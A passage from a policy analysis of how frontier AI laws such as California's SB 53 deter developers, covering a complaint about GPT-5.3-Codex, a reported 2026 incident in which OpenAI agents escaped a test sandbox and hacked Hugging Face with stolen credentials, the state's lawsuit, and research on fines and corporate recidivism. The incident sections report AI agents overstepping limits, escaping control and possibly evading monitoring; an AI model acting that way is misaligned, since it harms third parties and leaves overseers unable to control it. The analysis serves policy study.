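The reports then go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and California's public records law doesn't apply to them. Starting in January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined information from the reports. Confidentiality protects information that an attacker could use, but it also prevents journalists and watchdog groups from comparing what a developer told the state with what it told the public. Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review the developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's.

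Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps because they know what the company left out. SB 53 forbids a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But "covered employee" includes only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and a late amendment removed contractors. An engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of any law.

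SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and its low penalty cap would make one hard to fund. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million, so one violation could never meet that threshold. Even if California paid the same share without the threshold, an employee who reported one violation would receive at most $300,000, which may be less than the value of the company shares they would risk by reporting.

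Legislators dropped an independent audit requirement from SB 53 that would have made California less dependent on luck to find violations. Under an earlier draft, the auditor would have reported any substantial failure to follow the safety protocol and sent a summary to the Attorney General within 30 days. Without audits, the state has to find violations with its own staff. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

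The most detailed defense of California's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The report treats SB 53 mainly as a way of producing evidence. AI changes so quickly that acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The law therefore relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and lets government bodies check their claims. On this view, a modest fine is less of a defect, since it is meant to keep information coming until the state knows enough to write stricter rules.

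That argument depends on checking compliance, and Ziosi and colleagues concede that California has more to do. They want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it learns enough about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in safety frameworks as an open question of implementation. Few people can answer such questions. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

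Private verifiers are another possible source of expertise. SB 813, which the California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the Attorney General approve independent organizations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. A certified developer would have gained a defense against lawsuits over harm caused by its model. That defense would give developers a reason to let outsiders in, and it could be worth far more to them than avoiding a $1 million fine. But developers might choose the most lenient verifier, and victims would then lose some of their power to sue because of a certificate that meant little. Even verifiers whose pay doesn't depend on the result, like the auditors in Illinois, may hope that the developer will hire them again.

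### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

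The dispute was about a clause in OpenAI's framework that called for safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself if the model was rated "high" for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had given the model that rating, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

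If a court accepted that reading, it would find no violation. If the court rejected it, OpenAI could still argue that an honest misreading of its own document wasn't severe. The company can also rewrite the clause for future models. Ambiguity lowers w, the state's chance of winning in the formula, even when the facts are public.

The facts in this case were public only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the rating. A watchdog can compare two documents, but it can't tell whether a developer should have given a model a higher rating. A developer that discloses more is therefore easier to accuse, and one that tests less thoroughly may look more compliant.

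Fortune reported that OpenAI could face millions of dollars in penalties, which assumes that a court would count more than one violation. The Midas Project couldn't ask a court to decide this itself, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The group accused OpenAI again in September 2026 over further releases.

### The Hugging Face attack

The largest known failure of control came to light because the victim noticed it. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the system had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability.

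The fullest public account of the state's allegations is the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents running on experimental models. The state alleges that OpenAI had left out or removed some of the safeguards it builds into its public products, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

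This bears on d, the chance of discovery. If OpenAI didn't know about the attack, neither a report to the state nor an internal whistleblower could have revealed it while it was happening. A less capable victim might never have noticed it.

It is also doubtful that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. Public accounts mention no deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests losses near the $1 billion that would make it a catastrophe under the statute. The attack could still be reportable if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, but the state would have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The law may therefore not require a frontier developer to report losing control of hundreds of agents that then break into another company.

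Other duties might still apply. A large developer's framework must describe how it manages the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight, and breaking a promise made there is a violation even if nobody is hurt. Lawyers in the California Attorney General's Office allege that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. The alleged failure would violate SB 53 only if those policies were part of the published framework.

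### California v. OpenAI

Several states began investigating within weeks. Alabama joined a multistate letter to OpenAI in August and then issued a subpoena, as the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced on August 24. California opened a formal investigation the same month and served its own subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

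Bonta sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court, naming both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He alleges OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate controls. He says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, so the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated case. The complaint also describes unauthorized access to foreign government databases that held health information, and an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure in which agents gained administrator-level access.

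Much of the complaint is about evidence. Bonta accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation by refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes him as saying the subpoenas produced public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If this is accurate, the state had trouble learning the facts even after a public attack, a formal investigation and subpoenas. A developer that has merely skipped a test is much less likely to be caught.

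OpenAI disputes that it hides its problems. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

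California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up the profits from those practices. The order would require OpenAI to stop the risky activities with its models (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If the order slowed the testing of new models, it could cost the company much more than a fine.

The complaint's title page cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. Neither the title page nor the opening paragraphs cite SB 53. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue over a breach of another local, state or federal law. The state could therefore use a violation of SB 53 as one basis for an unfair-competition claim without seeking SB 53's own penalty.

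The older laws have two advantages over SB 53. They let a judge order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 mentions injunctions only to protect whistleblowers. They also do not require the state to prove that OpenAI broke its own framework.

### How unfair-competition penalties add up

The Unfair Competition Law caps its penalty at $2,500 per violation, one four-hundredth of SB 53's cap, but it can produce far larger totals because a company can commit many violations. *People v. Hyundai*, from the California Attorney General's Office, describes the penalties as mandatory "for each act of unfair competition". The statute doesn't define what counts as one act, so courts choose a unit that fits the case, such as each victim or each misleading advertisement.

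In California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge found that the company had marketed the implants deceptively. The judge counted about 275,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a companion law on false advertising, based largely on the number of brochures and other communications the company had distributed. The judge set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million. In 2022, an appeals court rejected part of the count and reduced the penalty to $302 million.

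The range of possible outcomes against OpenAI is even wider:

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control, under the Unfair Competition Law | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each loss of control, if each also violated SB 53 | 80 | $80 million |
| Each misled customer, if there were 100,000 | 100,000 | $250 million |
| Each misled customer, if there were 10 million | 10 million | $25 billion |

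The customer numbers are hypothetical, and no judge is likely to award $25 billion. Under the Unfair Competition Law, courts must consider how serious, persistent and willful the misconduct was, along with the defendant's assets and net worth. But as the table shows, the state's claim that OpenAI misled its customers may matter more financially than its claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents, because a false assurance can reach millions of people while a reckless test is one act.

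This fits poorly with the purpose of safety law. A developer that says little about its safeguards and then causes a serious accident could face a smaller penalty than one that makes exaggerated promises and causes a minor one. The public nuisance claim partly corrects for this because it concerns the danger itself. Courts order the defendant to end the nuisance, which can be expensive. California counties and cities won an order requiring three former makers of lead paint to pay $1.15 billion for its removal from homes. An appeal narrowed the order, and the companies eventually settled for $305 million.

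### The European Commission's inquiries

The EU has stronger tools for getting evidence because the Commission can fine a provider that withholds it. Its turnover-based cap on fines also leaves less to argue about when counting violations. By mid-October 2026, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

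The Commission may have trouble showing that the AI Act applies to an incident like the Hugging Face attack. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers tests on unreleased models. If they are right, the EU's much higher cap on fines wouldn't apply.

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court is known to have imposed a fine under any of the four frontier AI laws. New York's and Illinois's penalties haven't taken effect, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only four months ago. California's penalties have been available since January, but a court can impose them only if the Attorney General sues.

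## Evidence on whether fines and inspections deter companies

Frontier AI laws are too new to show how companies respond to their fines, so the evidence comes from older industries such as papermaking, construction and banking. Some researchers have counted violations before and after a penalty, and others have measured how far a company's share price falls when the public learns of its misconduct.

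### What the reviews found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is the broadest survey of research on whether laws, punishment, inspections and other official measures reduce lawbreaking by companies and their managers. The researchers searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies. They converted the results to common scales and averaged those from similar studies. Of the 25 averages, 16 pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them.

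The table shows the average correlations from studies that compared companies with one another. A positive number means that companies facing more of the measure broke the law less.

| Measure | Results pooled | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment alone | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Several measures together | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |

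These effects are small. A correlation of 0.114 means the measures account for only about 1% of the variation in lawbreaking between companies. The evidence on regulatory policy is also contradictory, because eight other results comparing groups of companies showed a large and significant improvement.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up by four of the same researchers, pooled 80 results from 58 studies. It again found that only combined measures deterred consistently, and it recommended that regulators use a mix of methods, including regular inspections and some cooperation or education. 3ie, which assesses policy research, has high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in the follow-up.

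The data in the 2014 review are compatible with punishment alone working just as well as combined measures. The effect of punishment alone narrowly missed statistical significance and the effect of combined measures narrowly reached it, but their confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

Two biases affect these averages in opposite directions. Simpson and colleagues found that older studies and those with weaker methods tended to report more deterrence, which suggests the true effect may be even smaller. But regulators also tend to inspect and punish the worst companies, so simply comparing punished companies with others can make punishment look useless or even harmful. The reviews also contain very little evidence about dangerous products. Environmental offenses account for 48% of the results and financial offenses for 30%, while consumer safety accounts for 0.6%.

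### Fines at paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, dealt with the second bias by following the same plants over time and adjusting for regulators' tendency to target the worst ones. They studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to measure and report their water pollution every month, so the data included violations even when no inspector had visited. Between 1988 and 1996 the mills committed 423 violations, and regulators imposed 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

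In the year after a mill was fined, the rate of violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, and the extra effect on the fined mill was too small to distinguish from zero. By the second year, the statewide reduction had shrunk to about 27%.

Shimshack and Ward argue that a fine changes what every mill believes about the regulator. Few violations led to a fine, and only eight of the 23 regulators in the study imposed any, so a mill that saw a neighbor fined had reason to raise its estimate of p, the probability of punishment in the deterrence formula. Studies that look only at the punished company miss most of this effect, which may be one reason the reviews found so little.

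The size of the fine mattered much less than whether there was one. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by only 0.11%. If that relationship held over a wide range of fines, doubling a fine would cut violations by about 7%, and multiplying it by ten would cut them by about 22%. California's decision to lower its proposed cap from $10 million to $1 million would then matter less than whether the Attorney General ever collects a penalty.

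But there are good reasons not to apply those numbers to AI developers. A mill could prevent many violations with better maintenance and more attentive staff, so a modest fine could easily exceed the cost of compliance. Federal law also allowed penalties of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, so a mill that saw its neighbor pay $48,000 could fear a much larger penalty itself. Under SB 53's cap, a developer has much less to fear from one violation, and the developer in the earlier example would skip its three-week test even if punishment were certain.

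Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from the 44 formal orders and notices of noncompliance that regulators issued without fines, either on the mills that received them or on other mills. This is a reason to doubt that letters and requests for information will change what AI developers do unless a penalty sometimes follows.

An extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did, and its effect had largely disappeared after a year. But the paper mills studied were already inspected about once a year and reported their own pollution every month, so the result is weak evidence about a first inspection in an industry that has had none. Illinois's yearly audits of frontier developers could do more than an extra inspection of a paper mill did, because they would give the state information it currently lacks.

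The estimate for fines is based on only 24 fines, so a few unusual cases could have influenced it. Still, a crude comparison gives nearly the same result, with violation rates 62% lower in the year after a fine than in other years. The researchers also found no sign that mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present, which would have suggested that they lied at other times. In a later paper, Shimshack and Ward showed that enforcement can also lead plants to pollute less than the law allows. Discharges vary unpredictably, so a plant that fears a fine has reason to aim below the limit.

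### Publicity about workplace safety

A fine usually brings bad publicity, which makes it hard to tell which of the two changes behavior. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson found a way to separate them. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety, adopted an internal rule that its offices would issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. A workplace that owes $41,000 has probably behaved much like one that owes $39,000, but it is more likely to appear in the local newspaper.

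Johnson compared later inspections around workplaces on either side of the cutoff, using 9,761 inspections of other workplaces in the same sector and within 5 kilometers. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near workplaces just above the cutoff than near those just below it. OSHA's offices didn't follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of the press release itself, about 1.68 fewer violations per inspection, which is 73% below the average of 2.3.

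The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.9 violations. A press release might therefore prevent less than a fifth of nearby violations or practically all of them. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the paper, says that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections. An earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017), put the figure at 40 or more. Either number would make publicity an efficient tool for an agency that can visit less than 1% of workplaces in a year.

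Companies had reason to fear the publicity. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, reports that Starbucks dropped a flavoring manufacturer one week after OSHA issued a press release about the manufacturer. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him their clients worried more about the press release than about the fine.

But the effect depended on the strength of unions. Within 10 kilometers, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations where unions were strong and had no effect where they were weak. Johnson found the same contrast between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions. The most likely explanation is that workers with bargaining power used the publicity to demand safer conditions.

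Some of this could apply to frontier AI. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor, so they have bargaining power even without a union. Large business customers can ask for assurances before they renew a contract. But the people at risk from an engineered disease have no such leverage, and most have no dealings with the developer. A press release may also add less, because newspapers already cover the leading AI companies every day, whereas few people would otherwise have heard about unsafe wiring at a local poultry plant.

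Even so, publicity is inexpensive, and California makes little use of it. Nobody can pressure a company over an incident that appears only in the state's anonymized annual summary. The state could name a developer that reported late or broke its framework without releasing technical details that would help an attacker. *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?*, a study of Ohio's water pollution rules, suggests that even simple disclosure can help. After Ohio required visible signs wherever facilities discharged pollution, violations fell by about a third and total discharges by about 8%.

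### What shareholders lose

Other research measures R in the fuller deterrence formula, which is the cost of lost business and other consequences beyond fines and damages. It mainly uses event studies. When news of misconduct breaks, researchers estimate how the company's shares would have moved that day given the rest of the market, and attribute the difference from the actual movement to the news. They then subtract the fines and damages investors expect the company to pay. The remainder, called the reputational loss, represents the profits investors expect the company to lose because customers, suppliers and lenders will offer it worse terms.

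*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 federal enforcement actions for false accounts in the United States from 1978 to 2002. The companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when the news came out. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $380 million. About $93 million of it would be a correction, because the false accounts had inflated the share price. Expected legal penalties would make up $33 million. The remaining $253 million would be lost reputation, more than seven times the expected penalties.

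The study shows that companies pay heavily when the public discovers accounting fraud, but not that the prospect of paying deters them. All 585 companies committed the violations anyway, perhaps because their managers didn't expect anyone to find out. The study can't show how many other companies the threat deterred, or how many committed fraud without getting caught.

American cases are also hard to measure because the news leaks out over months or years as investigations and lawsuits proceed. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied British cases, which are easier to measure. Until about 2011, Britain's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally said nothing about an investigation until they had finished it, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Investors rarely sued afterwards.

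Starting from 341 enforcement cases, Armour and colleagues estimated that reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fine. Shareholders evidently had more at stake than the fines themselves, which a columnist in *The Times* of London had dismissed at the time as "just another cost of doing business."

That multiple can't be applied to other fines. Armour and colleagues found that the reputational loss depended on who the victim was, was smaller for larger companies, and had no relationship to the size of the fine. Raising a fine from $1 million to $10 million therefore wouldn't necessarily make customers or investors react more strongly.

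### When the victims are strangers

British financial firms' share prices fell sharply after announcements that they had harmed their own customers or investors, but were unaffected when the victims were third parties, such as other traders in the market or people harmed by money laundering. This makes commercial sense because customers have good reason to leave a bank that cheats them, but can expect the same service as before from one that has harmed somebody else.

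Research on pollution, which mostly harms neighbors and the general public, supports the same conclusion. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies' shares fell after news of a violation, but only by about as much as the legal penalties. According to Mirova, an asset manager that summarized the paper, the sample contained 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the result and found no significant reputational loss in newer data either.

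| Misconduct | Main victims | Average reputational loss |
|---|---|---|
| False accounts, United States | Investors | More than 7.5 times the legal penalties |
| Financial misconduct, Britain | Mostly large losses where customers or investors were harmed | Nearly nine times the fine across all cases; none where third parties were harmed |
| Pollution, United States | Neighbors and the public | Not significant |

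In a column for VoxEU, Armour and his coauthors concluded that regulators should set much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties. Wehrly, who worked on both pollution studies, draws the same conclusion from the theory of optimal penalties, because legal penalties must make up for any shortfall in reputational penalties.

The frontier AI laws mainly address harm to strangers. If a criminal uses a model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims will have had no contract with the developer. If an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company, the developer's customers may be unharmed. But a developer that leaks its customers' files or corrupts their software would probably lose business even without a fine. The $1 million caps therefore fall furthest below what is needed to deter the harms that give customers the least reason to leave.

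One objection is that an AI accident tells customers more about the product than pollution does. Customers learn nothing about the quality of a mill's paper from its water pollution. But if an AI agent steals credentials and attacks a stranger's network, a bank that uses agents from the same developer has reason to worry about what they might do inside its own systems. How much business the developer loses would then depend on whether customers think its released products have the same flaw, and whether they have a safer supplier to turn to.

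Customers have also reacted to harm done to others. Johnson cites research showing that BP's sales volumes and profit margins fell significantly in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers. A disaster on that scale is very different from the routine pollution cases in the event studies, and an AI catastrophe would be even more visible. After one, investors would also expect governments to restrict the product.

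The one large AI case so far is inconclusive. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack early in a quarter in which its revenue rose nearly 50%. Customers didn't leave in large numbers, which fits the pattern for harm to third parties. But the company had also released popular new models, and revenue might have grown faster without the attack. Its annualized revenue stalled in the fall, which could have many causes.

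For a company as valuable as Anthropic, even a tiny loss of reputation would cost more than the state fines. The cap therefore hardly matters if managers expect customers and investors to react even slightly. If they expect no reaction, deterrence depends entirely on the fine and any lawsuits.

### Data-protection fines on technology companies

Data-protection fines are a closer comparison because they have fallen on companies more like frontier AI developers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, slightly more than the AI Act's 3%. In 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. The fine equaled about four days of Meta's revenue and a little over a quarter of the maximum.

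The case shows that a European regulator will impose a billion-euro fine on a large technology company, which makes the AI Act's cap more credible than it would be if no regulator had ever approached such a sum. It is much harder to establish whether the fine made other companies handle data more lawfully. Shimshack and Ward had monthly pollution readings from every mill, and Johnson had inspection results from thousands of workplaces that OSHA had never publicized. But data-protection regulators mostly learn about violations through complaints, breach reports and their own investigations, so a rise in recorded violations after a large fine could mean that companies were behaving worse or that regulators were looking harder.

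Meta's fine also concerned its own users, and the British findings suggest they would react. But users who dislike how a social network handles data may stay because their friends are there. Damage to its reputation deters a company only when the people it has wronged can easily go elsewhere. Business customers of AI developers can choose among several suppliers, so they have more power than Meta's users.

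### From hundreds of mills to a handful of developers

The finding that applies best to frontier AI is that companies learn from penalties on others. There are only a few frontier developers, and all have lawyers who follow every case. If California won a substantial penalty from OpenAI, OpenAI's competitors would know within hours. Bringing the first case under a new law, or deciding not to, may therefore influence the whole industry.

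The effect would probably fade, as it did at the mills, and rapid growth could make it fade faster. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, so a fine that seemed serious to its managers in the autumn of 2025 would have been about a twelfth as large relative to revenue a year later. A fixed cap therefore loses force as a company grows unless legislators keep raising it, while a cap set as a share of turnover rises with the company, after a delay.

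It is harder to tell whether a penalty prevents rare disasters, because too few happen to show whether the risk has changed. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of a catastrophic accident every year. Together they would have about one accident a decade. If a new penalty cut the risk by two-thirds, as the fines did at the mills, the chance of getting through ten years without an accident would rise from 36% to 72%. Whether an accident happened in that decade would therefore be only weak evidence of whether the penalty had worked.

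Regulators can learn faster by counting more frequent events, such as skipped tests, late reports and agents that escape their test environments. According to California, OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If that number fell by two-thirds in a year, the change would be easy to see, provided that OpenAI kept testing and counting in the same way.

A developer can lower its incident count by monitoring less or by defining an incident more narrowly. The mills had a strong reason to report honestly, because an employee who deliberately falsified a pollution report risked prison, while the company paid the fine for the pollution itself. Under SB 53, the penalty for lying about catastrophic risk is another fine on the company, with the same $1 million cap.

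## Why fined companies offend again

A fine on one paper mill led the whole industry to pollute less for a while, but some large companies have paid penalties repeatedly. Corporate recidivism, in which a company that has already been penalized commits another violation, looks like strong evidence against fines, because a company that has paid once knows what the penalty costs. How common it is depends on what one counts.

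### How many companies reoffend

Most American figures on repeat offending come from settlements in which a company avoids a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company keeps to agreed terms. In a non-prosecution agreement, they promise not to prosecute if the company keeps to similar terms.

In a September 2022 speech, Lisa Monaco, then the second-ranking official in the US Justice Department, said that between 10% and 20% of large corporate criminal settlements have involved repeat offenders (*Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks on Corporate Criminal Enforcement*). The department had already begun to tighten its policies for such companies. Stieglitz and Kuwana (2022) objected in *The Monaco Memo*, a paper for the US Chamber of Commerce, that the data didn't appear to support the new policies.

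*Soft on Corporate Crime* (Claypool, 2019), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 535 of these agreements since 1992. The department later brought new criminal cases against 38 of the companies, which held 78 of the agreements (15%). The 15% is a share of agreements, not of companies that reoffended. If each of the other 457 agreements went to a different company, the 38 make up only about 8% of the companies.

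Researchers disagree most about repeat offending in cartels, in which companies secretly fix prices. The economist John Connor put recidivism at 18% for 1990 to 2009, according to Ratner and Madiraju in *99 antitrust problems*. He counted any company that had joined more than one international cartel, even if it joined the second before being punished for the first. He also combined the records of companies that merged, so a newly merged company could have a long record without ever reoffending.

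Three Justice Department officials, Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011), replied to him in *Recidivism Eliminated*. They looked for companies that had joined a new cartel in the United States after a US conviction, starting in July 1999, and found none. Their definition of a relapse leaves out some troubling cases. A US court sentenced a subsidiary of the chemicals company Akzo Nobel for one cartel in July 2001, and another Akzo Nobel subsidiary stayed in a second cartel until December. The officials didn't count this because the company had joined the second cartel in 1998.

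| What was counted | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large US criminal settlements that involved a repeat offender | Monaco | 10% to 20% |
| Leniency agreements held by companies that later faced another criminal case | Claypool | 15% |
| Companies in the same data that later faced another criminal case | Calculated from Claypool | About 8% |
| Companies that US authorities prosecuted twice for foreign bribery | Today's General Counsel's *How Big Is the Risk of FCPA Recidivism?* (2021) | 13 of 240, or about 5% |
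| Companies in more than one international cartel, 1990 to 2009 | Connor, as reported by Ratner and Madiraju | 18% |
| Companies that joined a new US cartel after a US conviction, July 1999 to 2011 | Werden and colleagues | None |

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* (2022), prosecutors also give less weight to a criminal settlement signed more than ten years before the new conduct, or a civil one finalized more than five years before. Boeing agreed in June 2006 to pay $615 million to settle criminal and civil allegations that it had misused competitors' information to win government contracts. The conduct behind its later 737 MAX case began in November 2016, so the 2006 settlement would fall outside the ten-year window by a few months.

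Some AI developers belong to larger groups, so whether they are repeat offenders can depend on which companies' offenses count and under which laws. The European Commission has fined Google several times under competition law. Google is therefore a repeat offender if any offense by any part of the group counts, but not if only penalties under the frontier AI laws count.

### What a repeat offense proves

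Of Claypool's 38 repeat offenders, 36 had appeared on a list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. Yet about 70% of the companies the federal government prosecuted between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees, according to Public Citizen's *During Biden’s Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*. Public Citizen concludes that prosecutors go easy on big companies. That may be right, but many big companies would also reoffend simply because of their size.

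Suppose every group of 1,000 employees has a 1% chance of committing an offense each year, and a fine cuts this to 0.5%. In a company with 1,000 employees, the chance of another offense within five years falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. In a company with 200,000 employees, the expected number of offenses falls from ten to five, but the chance of at least one is still 99%. Anyone who counted only repeat offenders would conclude that the fine had failed, even though it had prevented half the offenses. A frontier AI developer has far fewer employees than a large bank, but its opportunities to break the rules grow with the number of models and agents it runs.

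Regulators also tend to watch a company more closely after penalizing it, which makes a second case more likely even if the company's behavior improves. Low detection, by contrast, makes repeat offenses look rarer than they are. Ratner and Madiraju cite research that puts the detection rate for cartels below 20%, so the officials who found no relapses could have missed most of those that occurred. Prosecutors will also usually record fewer repeat offenders when they resolve fewer cases, whether or not companies behave better. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counted 104 corporate criminal resolutions in 2024 and 74 in 2025.

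No official statistic can correct for all this, because the US government doesn't measure corporate crime rates the way it measures the rates of most other crimes (Lund and Sarin, 2021, *Corporate Crime and Punishment*). Recidivism shows that fines sometimes fail to deter, but we can learn little from it about how often they succeed, because nobody records the offenses that fines prevented.

Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, compared US public companies that settled federal criminal cases in different ways between 2003 and 2018. Those that signed agreements without a conviction were less likely to be prosecuted again, and she found no similar improvement among those that pleaded guilty. She thinks this is probably because the agreements usually require companies to change how they prevent misconduct. But the companies that signed them were more likely to break federal, state and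 local regulations afterwards.

Companies may reoffend partly because oversight ends too soon. According to Shirley, *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) found that violations at companies required to accept a government-appointed monitor fell during the probationary period and rose after it. Companies also had little reason to fear breaking an agreement. Claypool found that the department had held a company accountable for a breach only seven times in 535 agreements, and in four of those it merely extended the agreement.

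### The register of repeat offenders

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to make repeat offenders easier to spot with a public register. It proposed the register in December 2022 and adopted it in June 2024, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Rule Requiring Public Reporting of Non-Bank Enforcement Orders*. The rule, which the bureau later repealed, would have required financial companies other than banks to register court and agency orders against them for breaking consumer protection laws. The bureau said it wanted to "mitigate recidivism", according to the Federal Register notice of the repeal.

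RegReport's *CFPB rescinds rule on nonbank persons registry* (2025) says that the bureau's new leadership proposed withdrawing the rule in May 2025 and that the withdrawal took effect on October 29. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Rule Creating Registry for Nonbank Enforcement Actions* (2025), the bureau argued that companies would have passed the cost on to consumers, that the benefits were "speculative and unquantified", and that consumers were unlikely to use the register.

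The last objection overlooks the register's most likely users, regulators who wanted to know what a company had done in other states. The bureau's point about the benefits was stronger, because the orders were already public and officials could have compiled many of them without the companies' help. A similar register for frontier AI would cost very little, because only a handful of companies could appear in it.

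### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

In August 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, finalized an order against Facebook. The FTC alleged that the company had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly made it public. Facebook paid nothing, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Facebook agreed to stop misleading users about privacy, to run a privacy program, and to undergo outside audits for 20 years.

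Four months later, by the FTC's account, Facebook removed a notice on its main privacy page telling users that their friends' apps could collect their data. One such app later passed data on as many as 87 million people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The penalty was 9% of its revenue in the previous year, three times the maximum percentage that the EU's AI Act allows for frontier developers.

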